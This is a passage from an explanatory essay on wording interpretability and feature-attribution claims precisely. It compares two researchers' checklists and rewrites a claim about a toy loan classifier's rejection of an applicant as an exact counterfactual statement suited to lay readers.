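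Joshi and colleagues conclude that between 47% and 54% of claims use language above the level of their evidence, but their data suggest more uncertainty than that. The share of claims with this gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the seven models, and Opus 4.5 found it in only 42% when it repeated the grading with a fixed prompt. Agreement between the models was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The score for wording was below the target of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the level of the wording for only 34% of claims.

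The grading scheme is partly responsible. It puts "encodes" at level 3, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, so a researcher who uses a probe and writes "encodes" would have no gap between claim and evidence. The scheme also puts "the circuit" at level 3 because the phrase implies that no other part of the network could produce the behaviour. Elsewhere, Joshi and colleagues explain that uniqueness is not a matter of levels. A researcher who has shown that one set of components affects the output still needs to rule out other sets, which stronger evidence about the first set would not do.

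The count measures how a reader could interpret the wording, not what the researchers meant or whether their findings are sound. It covers only research on the internals of language models, so it doesn't estimate how often medical papers misread SHAP scores. It does show that such a count is feasible, and that the people making one must first agree on what ordinary verbs imply.

### Two checklists

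Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify three things. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. The intervention class is the set of changes needed to estimate it. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart.

The last of these is the least familiar, and Alice's table of single flips illustrates it. The rule "accept if male or owner", which ignores employment, gives the same outputs as the real rule on all five forms in the table. The other 11 possible forms could each receive either class, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 different classifiers would produce exactly this table. The experiment shows what f does with the five forms, but not which of these classifiers f is. Running f on an unemployed man's form would rule out half of them, including "accept if male or owner".

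Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for anyone who publishes attribution scores. It falls into three parts:

- The question: the classifier and the output to be explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline.
- The method: the value function or the way of perturbing the input, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms that hold, and the number of samples and random seeds.
- The evidence: a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known failure modes that may apply.

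Many of these items settle ambiguities that make scores hard to compare, such as whether a feature is a pixel or a region. The item on features also covers how a chart displays the scores. For Carl, having a job scores 0.05 and owning no property scores −0.45. A chart of absolute values would not show that having a job raised his chances and owning no property lowered them.

The sanity check replaces the trained classifier's parameters with random ones and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the classifier learned.

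The items also help when two methods give different explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study of six attribution methods and four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring each method's sampling error. The methods really disagree only if all of these match.

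To show that the checklist can be short, they complete it in one paragraph for a credit-risk model. They specify, among other things, that the output is the probability of default, the features are 14 columns of data, the reference sample has 1,000 records, and income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Another researcher could use the paragraph to reproduce the scores.

But someone could report all of this and then advise borrowers to reduce their debt ratio because it has a high score. Sarpong and Commey list causal misinterpretation as a failure mode, so it could come up under the tenth item, but their example mentions only the correlated features. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues addresses this problem directly and is better for deciding what to conclude from a score. Its users compare the level of their evidence with the level of their claim, list the alternatives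 they have not ruled out, and name the cases to which the claim applies. However, it is shorter and has no separate entries for the baseline or the definition of a feature, so Sarpong and Commey's checklist is better for establishing what a score is.

### One claim about Alice, rewritten

"Property ownership was a key factor in Alice's rejection" could mean almost any of the things that earlier sections distinguish. A precise version is:

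"The lender's classifier f rejects Alice's form as she submitted it, and accepts a copy in which the 'owner' entry is 1 instead of 0 and the other three entries are the same."

This version names six things, and a different choice for any of them would give a different claim.

| Element | In the precise version | With a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| System | The classifier f | For the process that leads people to repay or default, the experiment shows nothing |
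| Instance | Alice's form | On the form of an unemployed woman, the same edit changes nothing |
| Feature | The "owner" entry | Flipping the address entry changes nothing |
| Replacement | The value 1 | With an entry from a random applicant, f accepts her only as often as applicants own property |
| Output | The class that f returns | The error of the decision is unknown, because nobody knows whether Alice would have repaid |
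| Comparison | The form as submitted | Compared with a copy that lists her as male, adding property changes nothing |

The precise version is longer, but anyone with access to f can check it by running f twice. It also avoids the words "factor", "key" and "because", which readers could take to be about Alice's life or her ability to repay.

A precise claim can still mislead by omission. Changing "male" from 0 to 1 also gets Alice's form accepted. A lender who told her only about property would be telling her something true and exact but hiding the fact she would most want to know. Joshi and colleagues warn against presenting one sufficient component of a network as "the" mechanism, and the same applies here. An explanation of a rejection should list every single-feature change that would reverse it, or at least disclose that there are others.

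### Plain wording for lay readers

Few loan applicants want to read about baselines and replacement values. Afroogh and colleagues see this as a central paradox of the field. They argue that an explanation faithful to a complex model overwhelms most readers, and that making it simple enough to understand makes it unfaithful. They conclude that developers should stop trying to explain such models to the public and have experts verify the outputs instead. They compare this to acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors have prescribed safely for decades without fully understanding how it works.

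The paradox is real for anyone who wants to describe everything a large network does. But a claim about one altered form can be both short and exact, however complicated the classifier is. The lender could write to Alice:

"Our program would have approved this application if it had listed you as a property owner, or as a man, with everything else the same. This does not mean that owning property would make you better able to repay a loan."

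These two sentences keep the system, instance, features, replacements, output and comparison without technical terms. The second serves the same purpose as Tešić and Hahn's note, but it denies only the claim about repayment, not the true claim about the program. If buying a flat might change other entries on the form, as it would for Alice if she had to give up her job, the lender should add that too.

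Shapley scores are harder to simplify. Telling Carl that "your lack of property lowered your chances by 45 points" would leave out that his score of −0.45 is an average and depends on a comparison with other applicants. The objection that accurate wording is too complicated is therefore stronger for Shapley scores. It is a reason to give applicants the result of a specific edit and to keep the scores, with their full specification, for auditors and researchers.

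Simple wording also needs testing, and asking readers whether they like it is not enough. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. It would be better to ask readers of Alice's letter whether the program would accept the same form with a different address, and whether the letter gives any reason to think that property owners repay more often. The correct answer to both questions is no. If many readers say yes, the wording needs changing, even if they find it clear.

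Expert verification of a program's accuracy is valuable, but it doesn't show whether the program would have decided differently if one entry in an application had been changed. A lender's experts might confirm that its program predicts repayment as well as any other program. Alice would still not know that it would have accepted her if her application had listed her as a man. She could learn that only if someone changed the entry and ran the program again.
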